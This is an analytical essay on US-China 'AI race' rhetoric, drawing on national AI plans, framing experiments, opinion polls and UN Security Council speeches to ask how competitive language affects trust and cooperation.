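The White House published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan* in July 2025. Its first line puts the United States "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI, and in its epigraph Trump calls for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". Emmie Hine, writing in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *AI's Great Power Paradox*, finds only three substantive references to China in the plan. That count badly understates how competitive the plan is, because its premise is a race in which China is clearly the main opponent. The cooperation it proposes is mainly with allies.

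The Trump administration's idea of winning the AI race is less clear. David Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI, defined victory as a world that "runs on the American technology stack", meaning American chips, models and software. Under this definition, the race is a contest for market share, which has no obvious finishing line and in which the loser can still use AI.

American experts also disagree about how the Biden and Trump administrations have understood the AI race. Werbach (2025), in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, argues that the Biden administration saw a race that a country could lead without necessarily winning, whereas Trump's officials believe in an endpoint after which the winner dominates. Transformer gives nearly the opposite account, in which Biden's officials feared that the first country to build AGI would gain irreversible dominance, while several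 of Trump's advisers think AGI is nowhere near. If specialists in the United States disagree this much, officials in Beijing can hardly be sure what "winning" means, and a cautious official might well assume it means lasting American dominance.

Chinese plans also contain competitive language. Werbach quotes AI+, the plan Beijing released in summer 2025, as calling AI "a new focus of international competition". But the phrase appears in the 2017 plan, so China's government was describing AI as an international contest eight years before *Winning the Race*. Xi has also urged the country to "take the lead and win advantages" in AI. Werbach contrasts this with American talk of winning or losing, but the difference is fairly small, since only one country can be in the lead.

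AI+ is mostly about spreading AI through the Chinese economy. According to Transformer, it does not mention AGI or superintelligence, and its most urgent aims are to boost growth and cope with demographic problems. China's latest five-year plan, from March 2026, says only that the country will "explore development paths" for general AI. AI+ is closer to Sacks's idea of victory than the two governments' rhetoric suggests, because both aim for as many people as possible to use their country's AI, although AI+ concentrates on users at home.

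China's most cooperative language is in a separate document, the Global AI Governance Action Plan, which it released a few days after the American plan. In it, Beijing proposes a governance system built through the UN and offers to help developing countries design and use AI. Hine thinks such language probably mixes real conviction with diplomatic strategy. Comparing this plan with *Winning the Race* exaggerates the difference between the countries, because the Chinese text is for foreign audiences and the American one is mainly about domestic policy. It is fairer to compare *Winning the Race* with AI+. The American plan is still more competitive than AI+, but the difference is smaller.

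### Whether China is racing

In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh disputes the story that China is racing the United States to superintelligence and intends to use it to gain lasting dominance. Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that this story is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". In a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, he calls it plausible that AI will at some point allow the leading country to keep its advantage indefinitely. But he argues that China does not talk or act as though it were trying to reach that point first.

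Much of the public evidence suggests that China is not racing to build AGI. Transformer reports that Beijing has made no concerted effort to centralise computing power, which a serious state project to build AGI would need. China's top economic planners compare AI with the steam engine and electricity. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, but Zhipu raised only about $2 billion from investors, while Microsoft alone put $13 billion into OpenAI. This spending gap is weaker evidence than it looks, because Chinese firms have fewer advanced chips and less capital, and might spend less even if they were desperate to win. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing, but they cite an October 2025 news report that people in China were starting to talk about superintelligence.

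People who consider the rivalry real tend to point to China's industrial and military policies. FDD (2025), a hawkish Washington think tank, says China has built up national champions across its AI industry to strengthen its economy and armed forces. Kennedy (2025), in *AI Diplomacy in a Divided World*, emphasises civil-military fusion, China's policy of putting civilian technology at the service of the military. Yujia He and Richard Heeks provide textual evidence for this view in *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, quoting Chinese military lawmakers and experts who call AI-enabled capabilities "a focal point in major power competition", language that does not appear in AI+.

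The United States and China could end up in a security dilemma over AI even if their officials never used the word "race". Kot (2025), in *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race*, traces their rivalry to the difficulty of telling military AI from civilian AI. For example, a Chinese laboratory might train a model to recognise objects in satellite photographs. It may want to help farmers, but the same model could pick out targets, and an American analyst could not easily rule out that purpose.

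Most of this is compatible with what Ó hÉigeartaigh says. A country can modernise its armed forces with AI and aim to lead the industry by 2030 without trying to be first to superintelligence. There is strong evidence of rivalry but little public evidence that China is sprinting to superintelligence. Some of the disagreement is about the word "race". Babic and Wong (2026) call it a misnomer in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, while the historian Niall Ferguson, in a Hoover Institution (2026) working paper, describes two barely controlled races, one between companies and one between the superpowers. But a government that believes its rival is sprinting to superintelligence, when the rival is competing for industrial leadership, will overestimate both the risks its rival is taking and what it would itself lose by slowing down.

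The strongest case for racing accepts that cooperation would be valuable. *Promethean Rivalry* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, argues that the race is "unavoidably already underway" and that the United States should extend its lead as far as it can. It rates the potential for cooperation with China as negligible on the use of AI to strengthen state power, low on military norms and genetic engineering, and medium-low on catastrophic risks. Its main reasons are that the two governments hold different values and that China has a poor safety culture.

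The British officer who assessed the railway to Seistan overlooked the option of both sides refraining from building. CNAS considers that option but rejects it because it does not expect China to keep its side. In the trust dilemma's terms, CNAS sets p too low for cooperation to be worth the risk. Different values alone do not justify such a low figure, because the United States and the Soviet Union differed at least as much and still worked together in space, as CNAS itself describes. China's safety culture is a better reason for doubt, because a government that means to keep a promise may still fail to control its own companies. The September agreement doesn't really contradict CNAS's forecast, because the incident channel falls under catastrophic risks, where CNAS was least pessimistic.

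### Companies and the race story

The day after attending Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, ran a full-page advertisement in the *Washington Post* telling the new president that America "must win the AI war". *When the Chips Are Down* (2026), by Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors, argues that technology companies have spread the race story because it helps them win contracts and avoid regulation. One of the four uses Wang's advertisement to introduce this argument in an article for *Transformer*.

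According to a *New Yorker* report that Transformer cites, Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officials in 2017 about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company would need billions in government money to keep pace. One official later concluded that this was just a sales pitch. When the White House asked for comments on its AI plan in 2025, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and brought it into every policy proposal. The plan the government eventually published had only three substantive references to China, by Hine's count.

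Companies were citing competition with China well before the current AI boom. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology firms, reports that Mark Zuckerberg went into a 2018 congressional hearing with notes saying that a break-up of Facebook "strengthens Chinese companies". In 2021 twelve former security officials made a similar case against new competition laws, and *Politico* found that all twelve had ties to organisations funded by or linked to large technology companies.

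An interested party can still be right, and Transformer grants that some of those who tell the story believe it. Firms also don't control how governments respond. Biden's 2021 order on competition, for example, rejected the claim that America needs domestic monopolies to match foreign ones. *Mainframes* found that senators and defence officials were also early promoters of the frame, using it to demand change. Policymakers hear other frames too. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, identifies economic and ethical frames alongside the geopolitical one, all promoted by people who hope to influence AI policy.

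Companies also use the race frame to argue for opposite policies. Anthropic has invoked the danger of China building powerful AI first to support tighter limits on chip sales. Nvidia, which makes the chips, says America wins by selling its technology to the world. The frame makes the issue seem urgent, but because both firms want the United States to win, the frame alone gives a government no reason to prefer one policy over the other. This makes it hard to predict what a government will do from how competitive its language is.

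People who study race language can also be close to policymaking. CSET's researchers warned that a competitive narrative could undermine international work on standards and safety. But Transformer, citing *Wired*, reports that several people who had overlapped at CSET and the White House science office did key work on the 2022 chip controls. CSET also received money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that worries about catastrophic risks from AI and is Transformer's main funder. These ties don't discredit the counts or the reporting, but they do suggest that an organisation can dislike arms-race language and still supply people who favour restricting a rival.

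### Older fears of Asia

He and Heeks reviewed 62 academic publications on the idea of an "AI cold war" and found repeated claims that Americans exaggerate what China can do. Some of the evidence for these claims is out of date. In 2024, one author counted 61 notable models from the United States and 15 from China, but this was before DeepSeek's R1 model alarmed Washington. Critics also argue that the cold war narrative feeds racialised hostility.

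Kerry McInerney makes this second argument most fully. McInerney asks why Americans so readily believe the story of a Chinese threat, while other critics mostly ask how race rhetoric affects safety or international relations. McInerney traces the story's appeal to the "yellow peril", a fear dating from the nineteenth century that Asian peoples would overwhelm the West. On this reading, American writers who describe China as technically brilliant but indifferent to ethics or individual life are drawing on an old stereotype as well as on facts about the Chinese state. One of McInerney's examples is a 2021 report by the National Security Commission on AI, a body that advised Congress and the president. The report said that China's plans and progress "should concern all Americans".

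That sentence shows how difficult the argument is to test, because it could express either prejudice or a sober response to a government that had announced it would lead the world in AI. During the Cold War, American officials also exaggerated Soviet strength, and made policy on the basis of a "bomber gap" and a "missile gap" that turned out not to exist. Americans can evidently inflate a threat without anti-Asian prejudice. A better test would be to compare how American writers describe Chinese and Russian AI programmes of similar size and purpose, or how they wrote about Japanese technology in the 1980s, when Japan was an ally.

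If McInerney is right, race language could damage trust in a way the formal models leave out. In those models, a state worries about what its rival wants. But a Chinese reader who detects contempt for Chinese people in general may conclude that no change in Beijing's conduct would be enough.

### How Chinese scholars read American race language

Xiao Qian, deputy director of a centre for international security at Tsinghua University in Beijing, discusses American race language in *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust* (2026), an article for the website *China-US Focus*. Xiao interprets the call in American documents for "winning the AI race" as a signal that AI had formally entered the main arena of geopolitical rivalry, and describes a widespread belief in China that a "strategic intent to contain China's development" lies behind American talk of security.

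In *Beyond the AI Race*, Xiao, who follows the debate in Beijing, explains how the language could have this effect. If officials assume that one side's gain is always the other's loss, they will interpret even a defensive precaution as a strategic move. The race frame also makes cooperation politically difficult, because whoever proposes it seems to be conceding an advantage. These are the second and third steps in the critics' argument.

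But Xiao does not separate the words from the policies. In the same *China-US Focus* article, Xiao also complains about alliances that shut China out of making the rules for AI, which a Chinese reader would presumably resent whatever American officials called them. Official Chinese statements also mix the two. According to He and Heeks, Beijing dismisses talk of a new cold war as an attempt to "attack and smear" China, but also uses the phrase "cold war mentality" to criticise measures that keep Chinese firms from buying foreign technology. That second complaint is mainly about the measures.

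Xiao also writes in English for an audience that includes Americans, and has an interest in persuading them to tone down their language. The account may still be sincere, but it is a less reliable guide to what Chinese leaders think than a private memorandum would be.

According to Xiao, Western thinking holds that governments build trust gradually through rules and transparency, while China's diplomatic culture more often treats trust as a precondition for cooperation. This complicates the theory of reassurance, because a Chinese government that thought this way would be slow to accept the small, low-risk bargains Jervis recommended. A loss of trust would also do more harm than Western negotiators expect. Yet Xiao recommends starting with narrow technical cooperation, including ways to communicate about AI incidents, without waiting for trust. The two governments agreed to something very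 similar in September 2026.

Samm Sacks, an American researcher on Chinese technology policy, was at a conference in Shanghai when the White House released its AI plan, *Winning the Race*. Transformer reports that a Chinese participant at one meeting pointed to the plan's opening line about global dominance and said that it made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. If that is typical, American race language weakens the people in China who are most inclined to cooperate. They could lose the argument for caution even if Chinese leaders did not take the words as proof of hostile aims. One unnamed participant is very little to go on, but the remark is the most specific evidence in these texts because it concerns a particular sentence rather than American policy in general.

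Anyone in Beijing who predicted American conduct from American statements would often have been wrong. In the spring of 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was "letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard". Around the same time, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the American and Chinese governments were considering official talks on AI and that Bessent was leading the effort. By September he was working out the incident channel with Chinese officials.

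## What experiments and opinion surveys show

Experiments give better evidence of how race language affects the people who hear it than counts like CSET's, which show only how often the language is used. Researchers put groups of people in the same situation, describe it to each group in different words, and see whether the groups behave differently.

### One game with two names

The best-known experiment of this kind is by Liberman, Samuels and Ross (2004). Pairs of people played seven rounds of a prisoner's dilemma for real money. Some heard it called the Wall Street Game and others the Community Game, but the rules and payoffs were the same. About 70% cooperated in the first round of the Community Game, compared with about 30% in the Wall Street Game. *Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects* (2023), which reviews eleven experiments on game names, puts the average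 gap at 34.6 percentage points among 48 players.

One version of the experiment involved American college students, and another involved Israeli pilots and their instructors. The researchers also asked people to predict from the players' reputations who would cooperate. The predictions did not identify the players who cooperated, and the people making them greatly underestimated the effect of the game's name. People who dismiss talk of an AI race as mere words could be making the same mistake.

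The result would be odd if the players had cared only about their payoffs in a prisoner's dilemma, so many of them evidently cared about more than money. Someone who dislikes cheating a cooperative partner but also dislikes being cheated is in a trust dilemma and needs to guess what the partner will do, and the name may have helped these players guess.

Later experiments produced smaller and less consistent effects. Ellingsen and colleagues (2012) found a gap of 18.5 points among 448 people who played a single round. Columbus, Münich and Gerpott (2020), in *Playing a different game*, ran two studies with 1,615 people in total. The game's name mattered when players could only cooperate or refuse, but not when they could choose how much to cooperate. Many government decisions on AI are more like the second case, since a state can share some of its safety research and keep the rest secret. Several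 other experiments found no clear effect, and a few found the reverse. *Social Framing Effects in Leadership* (2020), for example, reports that people contributed more when the game was called Wall Street.

With only 48 players, luck could have exaggerated the original effect. But those players also met the same partner seven times, whereas most later experiments lasted one round. *Accounting for preferences and beliefs* reports an experiment with 188 people in Zurich that tested both one round and ten. Players in groups of four decided how much of their 20 points to put into a common pot, which the researchers multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally. The game's name made no difference when people played once. Over ten rounds, in groups that changed each round, people contributed more under the Community name than under the Wall Street name. Governments deal with each other repeatedly, so the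 ten-round result is probably more relevant to them.

The effect of a name also depends on what it brings to mind. Eriksson and Strimling (2014), in *Spontaneous associations and label framing have similar effects*, describe an experiment in which the word "community" raised contributions in Switzerland and lowered them in Germany, probably because the German word, *Gemeinschaft*, has bad historical associations in Germany but not in Switzerland. Talk of an AI race could similarly mean something different to a Chinese official than to an American voter. Eriksson and Strimling also cite a 1974 study in which people cooperated more when they thought the game represented "international negotiations" than when they thought it represented "economic bargaining". David Sacks's view of the AI race as a contest for market share sounds more like economic bargaining.

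Eriksson and Strimling's studies suggest that people who aren't told a game's name supply one themselves. They described an unnamed contribution game to 193 Americans, and 61% said it reminded them of teamwork. Those people said they would give 56 of 100 units on average, and the rest said 45. Answers were similar when the researchers named the game for other participants, who said they would give 57 units in the Teamwork Game and 41 in the Paying Taxes Game. With real money at stake, the gap between the names shrank to about 9 units and narrowly missed statistical significance. If officials behave the same way, dropping the word "race" from speeches may change little, because those who already see AI as a contest will still see it as one.

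Researchers disagree about why a game's name affects how people play it. Ellingsen and colleagues found that the effect disappeared when one player moved first and the other saw that move before choosing. If the name had made people kinder, it should still have had an effect, so they concluded that names change what people expect of each other. *Social Framing Effects in Leadership* supports this conclusion, because the effect it reports disappears after controlling for players' beliefs. Columbus and colleagues found instead that names change how much people see their interests as opposed, and that beliefs about the other player do not explain the effect.

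If race language works mainly by changing expectations, a government could correct the damage by letting its rival see what it is actually doing, much as the framing effect disappeared when the second player could see the first player's move. This would not help much if the language convinces officials that their interests are opposed.

### From players to governments

Names probably matter less between governments than between players in a laboratory. The players had little else to go on, while American and Chinese officials can draw on decades of dealings, intelligence reports and each other's trade restrictions. The name in these experiments also came from a researcher with no stake in the result, whereas talk of a race comes from one of the rivals. The other rival might dismiss it as empty talk or take it as a threat, and these experiments tested neither reaction.

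*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) draws on more realistic exercises, in which people play the parts of states and AI companies. Cooperation proved to be a major challenge. The paper argues that the money, power and control that advanced AI offers inevitably tempt powerful actors to see it as a race and neglect the dangers they share. That supports the defenders' view that the rivalry produces the competitive language. But the exercises did not compare different wordings, and players may already have picked up the idea of a race from the news.

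### The arms race experiment of 2018

Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, ran an experiment on American rivalry with China over AI. The polling firm YouGov surveyed 2,000 American adults for them from 6 to 14 June 2018. All respondents first read that leading analysts believed an "AI arms race" was beginning, with both countries investing billions of dollars in AI for uses such as surveillance, autonomous weapons and propaganda. The researchers then randomly assigned them to four groups.

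- The control group read nothing more.
- The nationalist message reported that some military and technology leaders wanted the government to invest much more in AI to stay ahead of China. It quoted a leaked memo by a senior national security official, which compared China's efforts to the Manhattan Project.
- The war-risk message warned that the two countries might rush out military systems that they did not fully understand or control, and that accidents could escalate to nuclear weapons. It quoted Elon Musk's view that competition for AI superiority was the likeliest cause of a third world war.
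- The common-humanity message gave the same warning in the same words but ended with the physicist Stephen Hawking, who said AI could be the worst event in the history of civilisation but that researchers could also create it "for the good of the world".

People then rated two statements, in random order, from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this worsened the arms race. The other was that it should work hard to cooperate with China to avoid the dangers of an arms race, even if this meant giving up some American advantages. Examples of cooperation included joint work between laboratories and common safety standards.

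| Message | People | Agreed with investing more | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 510 | 49% | 14% |
| Nationalist | 505 | 48% | 17% |
| War risk | 493 | 46% | 20% |
| Common humanity | 492 | 50% | 13% |

Only the war-risk message had a statistically significant effect, slightly reducing support for military investment. Center for the Governance of AI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, the researchers' own account, reports a 27% reduction. This may refer to the average score, which fell from about 0.6 to about 0.4 on a scale from −2 to 2. It cannot mean percentage points, since agreement fell by only three. Support for cooperating with China hardly changed, at 49% in the control group, 46% after the nationalist message and 50% after the war-risk message.

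Even the one significant effect deserves some caution. The researchers tested three messages on two statements. If no message had a real effect and the six tests were independent, the chance that at least one would look significant would still be about one in four. The common-humanity message contained the same warning about accidents and nuclear escalation, yet had no such effect. Either Musk's remark about a world war made the difference, or the result was partly luck.

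The nationalist message was full of race language and did not raise support for military spending, but race language may still make the public more hostile. The control group had also read about an arms race, so the experiment never compared a message about a race with one that didn't mention it. The opening sentence may already have had whatever effect the frame has. With about 500 people in each group, the experiment could also easily have missed a difference of less than about six percentage points.

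The experiment took place more than four years before ChatGPT, and Americans have heard much more about both AI and China since then. A limited search found no later experiments that vary language about an AI race, but it did not look separately for studies of Chinese respondents or of officials. In the closest study found, *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), people in seven countries, including China, chose between regulatory packages with different features. On average they preferred safety to innovation and international rules to national ones, and the preference for international rules was stronger for military AI than for AI in workplaces or policing. This suggests that people are open to cooperation on the subject where rivalry is most intense. But this study did not vary whether people heard about a race, so it cannot show whether that would have changed their answers.

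### What Americans want from AI policy

Most Americans want their country to lead in AI, though how strongly they seem to want it depends on the answer options in the poll. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports a survey of 3,488 adults, conducted from 22 to 28 June 2026, that asked how important it was for the United States to be the world's leader in developing AI. 43% said it was "extremely" or "very" important, 34% said "somewhat", and 22% said "not too" or "not at all".

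RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) sounds much more emphatic. In spring 2025, RAND asked 2,000 Americans how important it was for their country to lead the world in AI development and use, on a scale from 0 (unimportant) to 10 (critical to the national interest). Of those surveyed, 37% chose 10 and 72% chose 6 or higher. RAND called the answer "a resounding yes" on whether the public shares the White House's view that AI is a contest the country must win.

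The two surveys may have found nearly the same opinions. Including those who answered "somewhat", 77% of Pew's respondents consider American leadership important, close to RAND's 72%. RAND's conclusion also goes further than its question, which was about leading and did not mention winning.

RAND also asked how concerned people would be if China became the world leader in AI, and 38% chose the highest rating. People who knew more about AI considered American leadership more important but were no more worried about China. RAND infers that the worry comes from broader attitudes to China rather than from fears about AI itself. This fits the defenders' argument that rivalry explains the distrust, although a single survey cannot rule out that years of talk about an AI race helped form those attitudes.

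Survey answers about AI leadership change when keeping the lead means accepting looser rules. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports a survey of 2,702 registered voters that the polling firm Change Research conducted from 3 to 7 April 2026. When asked to choose, a majority preferred stricter AI rules even if this could mean giving up the lead to China. In the firm's March 2025 survey of 2,299 voters, a majority also preferred stricter rules even if they made American companies somewhat less competitive. However, a majority in that survey also wanted to keep the lead and slow China's progress. Swartz does not give the size of these majorities or the exact wording of the questions.

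These answers are consistent. When a pollster asks about leadership and safety separately, respondents can agree with both without giving up either. A forced choice shows which matters more to them, and many voters have personal reasons to choose safety. In Change Research's survey of 1,741 voters from 5 to 18 February 2026, 70% expected AI to make their lives somewhat or very different within five years. Of those, 43% expected the change to be negative and 25% positive. Some voters may also doubt that safety rules would make the country lose its lead.

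The wording of a forced-choice poll can make one option sound more attractive than the other. TIME reported a June 2024 poll of 1,040 Americans by the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for caution in AI development. It found that 75% of both Democrats and Republicans preferred "taking a careful controlled approach" to moving as fast as possible to be first. The careful option included keeping dangerous tools away from terrorists and foreign adversaries, which few people would oppose. A choice between beating China and adding regulations would probably have produced less support for caution.

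Wanting strict rules also doesn't mean trusting China. In the same poll, 63% wanted to make it illegal to export powerful AI models to potential adversaries such as China. Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, cite two of the institute's polls from late 2023. In one, 59% supported an agreement with China to ban AI in drone warfare, and in the other, 71% disapproved of Nvidia selling China high-performance chips. Similarly, Zhang and Dafoe found in 2018 that people's views on military investment had almost no correlation (−0.05) with their views on cooperation with China. A large part of the American public seems willing to both restrict China and make agreements with it, and the government did both in 2026.

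### Elite students in Beijing

In April 2024, Corvino and Li surveyed 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking universities, many of whose graduates go on to influential positions. Eighty percent agreed that AI would do more good than harm, but 85.3% said the Chinese government should regulate it. A worldwide pause of at least six months on developing large AI systems had less support, with 35% in favor and 43% opposed.

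One question asked whether AI "will be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States". About 61% of the students disagreed and 26% agreed. Most therefore thought cooperation was necessary for safe development, which in the terms of the trust dilemma means they thought joint cooperation had a high payoff. This does not show that they trusted the United States, because a student could believe that and still expect Washington to cheat.

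Corvino and Li warn that people in authoritarian countries may give safe answers rather than honest ones. The survey was anonymous, but the students had to submit their WeChat IDs to be paid, and support for both regulation and cooperation matches the government's position. Their answers on extinction may be more reliable, because that question was less political. The students ranked AI that escapes human intentions as the least likely of several causes of extinction, below nuclear war, climate change, natural disasters and pandemics. If Chinese leaders agree, the danger from AI may not be enough to make them prefer cooperation, however much they trust Washington.

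### Trust, voters and leaders

The experiments on names show that wording can sometimes change what individuals do, and the polls show that it can change what people say they want. Neither measures trust between governments. The closest evidence is a 2018 survey in which Zhang and Dafoe asked Americans how likely it was that the United States and China could cooperate on various AI problems. The average answers ranged from 40% for preventing intrusive surveillance to 48% for making AI systems share human values. But these were ordinary Americans' guesses, and a person can think cooperation is possible without expecting Beijing to keep a particular promise.

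Public opinion could still matter if it stops a leader who has promised victory from making deals, as critics of AI race language fear. The surveys offer limited support for this. Pew found that 54% of Republicans consider American leadership in AI extremely or very important, compared with 34% of Democrats, so a Republican president might have more to lose by seeming to make concessions. Pew also found that 36% of Americans think China is ahead in AI, while 12% think the United States is, and voters who believe they are losing may dislike concessions. But the Change Research polls suggest that many voters would accept a real sacrifice for safety, and a channel for reporting incidents would require a far smaller sacrifice than giving up the lead.

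*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) suggests that public opinion leaves governments considerable freedom on military AI. The survey covered 9,000 people in nine countries, including China and the United States, in January 2026. People in every country were least willing to support weapons that kill without human control, but they did not categorically oppose military AI. Those who saw AI as beneficial were the most supportive. Unexpectedly, people who saw greater risks in AI also tended to be more supportive, perhaps because they thought their country could not safely go without a dangerous technology. If so, warnings about AI could increase public support for an arms race as well as for safety rules.

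Political scientists call this kind of opinion a permissive consensus, in which the public lets leaders act within broad limits without demanding any particular policy. Leaders can also disregard public opinion; when the AI Policy Institute found large majorities for caution in 2024, Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law. A government that can ignore voters who want more regulation can probably also make a modest agreement with China without their permission. Members of Congress, party activists and companies may constrain a president more than the general public does, and none of these surveys covers them. Chinese leaders do not face competitive elections, so public opinion probably constrains them less directly.

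A better test would ask voters to judge a president who signs an AI safety agreement with China. Some would first read that the president had promised to win the AI race, and others that the president had promised only to make AI safe. If the first group judged the president more harshly, race language would measurably reduce voter support for a president who signs such an agreement. If the two groups reacted alike, leaders could talk about winning and still make a deal without losing additional voter support.

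## What delegates told the Security Council in 2023 and 2024

Polls and laboratory games show how voters and students react, but it is diplomats who negotiate with rival states, and at the Security Council they speak for their governments. British foreign secretary James Cleverly chaired the Council's first formal meeting on AI on 18 July 2023, and US secretary of state Antony Blinken chaired the second on 19 December 2024, each while his country held the Council presidency.

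Security Council Report, an independent organisation that follows the Council's work, described the 2023 meeting as a signature event of Britain's Council presidency and used the same phrase for the meeting held under the American presidency. The hosts therefore had some reason to present themselves as leaders on AI, and the other powers had some reason to deny them that role. Delegates risked little by doing so, since they did not have to agree on anything. Security Council Report expected no outcome from the 2023 meeting.

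### How to read a Council speech

The major powers' speeches usually described AI, accused other countries of misconduct, offered something to the rest of the world, and named the forum where governments should deal with it. These parts are worth considering separately because a speech can be friendly in one and hostile in another.

The description shows whether a government uses competitive framing. The accusation shows whom it blames and whether it blames them for their words or their actions, which matters most for the critics' claim. Offers show whose support the speaker wants, and they mostly go to developing countries, which make up most of the UN's membership. Governments often prefer forums where they have more influence. In the General Assembly every state has one vote and rich countries are a minority, while a coalition that Washington puts together is likely to follow Washington's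 agenda.

The speeches show each government's official position and which grievances it expects other countries to share. If two of a government's ambassadors make the same complaint in different years, it is probably policy and not one person's irritation. But we can't judge from the speeches how far Washington and Beijing trust each other. A government may accuse a rival of bad faith mainly to appeal to countries that are choosing whose AI to buy, and a government that expects a rival to cheat may sound friendly for the same reason.

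Delegates who write their speeches in advance can still respond to the host's concept note, a short paper that sets out the topic. Britain sent its note to the UN four days before the 2023 meeting, according to the official record of the Security Council's *9381st meeting* (2023). That gave other governments a few days to prepare a response to Britain, but not to the other speakers.

### July 2023

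China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, devoted most of *2023 Remarks by Ambassador Zhang at the UNSC Briefing on AI* (Zhang, 2023) to principles that few governments would dispute. Zhang called AI a double-edged sword, warned against letting it become "a runaway wild horse", and wanted people to be able to stop it at critical moments. But Zhang also accused "a certain developed country" of building "exclusive small clubs" in pursuit of "technological hegemony", and of acting to "maliciously obstruct the technological development of other countries".

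Zhang was probably criticizing American controls on selling advanced chips to China, though he did not name the United States. How strongly he hinted at it depends on the translation. China's own English text uses the singular, which the South China Morning Post's *China hits out at 'a certain country'* also quoted, but the official UN Security Council record has "certain developed countries". Chinese nouns usually do not distinguish singular from plural, so translators have to choose. A single developed country that seeks technological hegemony can hardly be anyone but the United States, while the plural could also include allies such as Japan and the Netherlands, which restricted sales of chipmaking machines.

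The UN's press release, *International Community Must Urgently Confront New Reality of Generative, Artificial Intelligence*, reports Zhang's remarks on ethics, safety and equal access for developing countries but omits his accusation about clubs and hegemony. This makes China's speech look much more conciliatory than it was.

Zhang mainly offered developing countries a larger role, with equal access to AI products and more say in decisions about them. Zhang wanted the UN to coordinate the rules and suggested that the Security Council could study how AI affects conflicts.

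The American delegate, Jeffrey DeLaurentis, said AI had "incredible promise" but could also intensify conflict through misinformation and cyberattacks, according to the United Nations summary. He presented a political declaration on responsible military use of AI, written by the United States, which invited every UN member to endorse it. ThePrint reported that he also warned that no country should use AI to censor or repress people. He did not name the country he was accusing, but China was an obvious candidate.

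Zhang objected to how the United States treated other countries, while DeLaurentis objected to how some governments treated their own citizens. Neither complained that the other side was calling AI a race. A government could accept both complaints as true, which may be why neither delegate had to answer the other.

ThePrint reported that Russia's delegate, Dmitry Polyanskiy, questioned whether the Council should discuss AI at all. China and the United States disagreed about who was abusing the technology, but both were willing to discuss it in the Council.

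### Informal meetings and an earlier complaint

Britain and China could both claim to have brought AI to the Council. António Guterres, then the UN secretary-general, thanked Britain for convening the Council's first debate on AI. Zhang said that a meeting on emerging technologies, which China organised in 2021, was the first to bring technologies such as AI to the Council's attention.

That was an Arria-formula meeting, an informal gathering that Council members can call without putting it on the official agenda. China co-hosted it with Egypt, Kenya, Mexico, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. In a speech there, the UAE Mission to the UN (2021) praised China for raising the subject and said that technology could be "a peace enabler, but also a disruptor". Delegates struck much the same balance between promise and danger in 2023, although the earlier meeting had a Chinese chair and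 no formal record.

Elected members also organised informal meetings on AI. Albania and the United Arab Emirates chaired one on hate speech and false information, where Melissa Fleming, the UN's head of communications, urged AI companies to put safety and rights before profit, according to a UN account. Switzerland held another in May 2024 on how AI could help peace operations. Delegates could discuss both subjects in practical terms without saying who was ahead in AI. The UN keeps no official record of such meetings, so they are much harder to use as evidence of what the major powers said about each other.

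Zhang had made a version of the 2023 complaint more than a year earlier, in a formal Council meeting on technology and security. The record of the UN Security Council's *9039th meeting* (2022) shows that the United States was presiding. "The world of science is not a zero-sum battlefield," Zhang said, according to Macau Business, adding that innovation "should not produce only one champion".

This is the closest Zhang came to objecting to competitive framing itself. But Zhang then complained that some governments had stretched the idea of national security and were suppressing other countries' high-tech companies, so even here the objection was mainly to what governments did. The meeting took place in May 2022, about five months before the United States announced its broad chip controls, so the dispute began before those controls, though they may explain the sharper wording of 2023.

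### December 2024

At the second meeting, the three powers set out their positions on AI at greater length than at the first. The UN Security Council's *9821st meeting* (2024) contains all three speeches.

| | United States (Blinken) | China (Fu Cong) | Russia (Nebenzia) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description of AI | Capable of "enormous good", but useful to hackers and repressive governments | A "double-edged sword" for security and development | A source of national sovereignty that may widen the gap between rich and poor countries |
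| Accusation | Unnamed "repressive regimes" spy on journalists and dissidents | Unnamed countries form "small cliques" and put up discriminatory barriers | The United States imposes rules on others and exempts itself |
| Offer | Safety standards, military guidelines, training and data | Training and other help for developing countries | Technical assistance and joint projects |
| Preferred forum | The Security Council, alongside coalitions that include American allies | The UN as the "main channel" | UN bodies other than the Security Council |

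Blinken argued that the United States has a responsibility to influence how AI develops because it is home to the world's leading technology firms. The United States had persuaded those firms to make safety commitments, and the Group of Seven rich democracies had then turned them into a code of conduct for developers everywhere. Nearly 60 governments had accepted American-led guidelines for military AI, and the General Assembly had adopted an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI without a vote. Blinken described the result as a "global consensus" and wanted the Council to help "set, update and eventually enforce international norms on AI".

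A government outside these groups could see the same history as Americans writing rules with their friends and then asking everyone else to obey them. But Blinken did not describe AI as a race or say that any country had to win. He credited China with a second General Assembly resolution, on helping developing countries build and use AI. His speech was much milder than the later *Winning the Race* plan, which called for global dominance.

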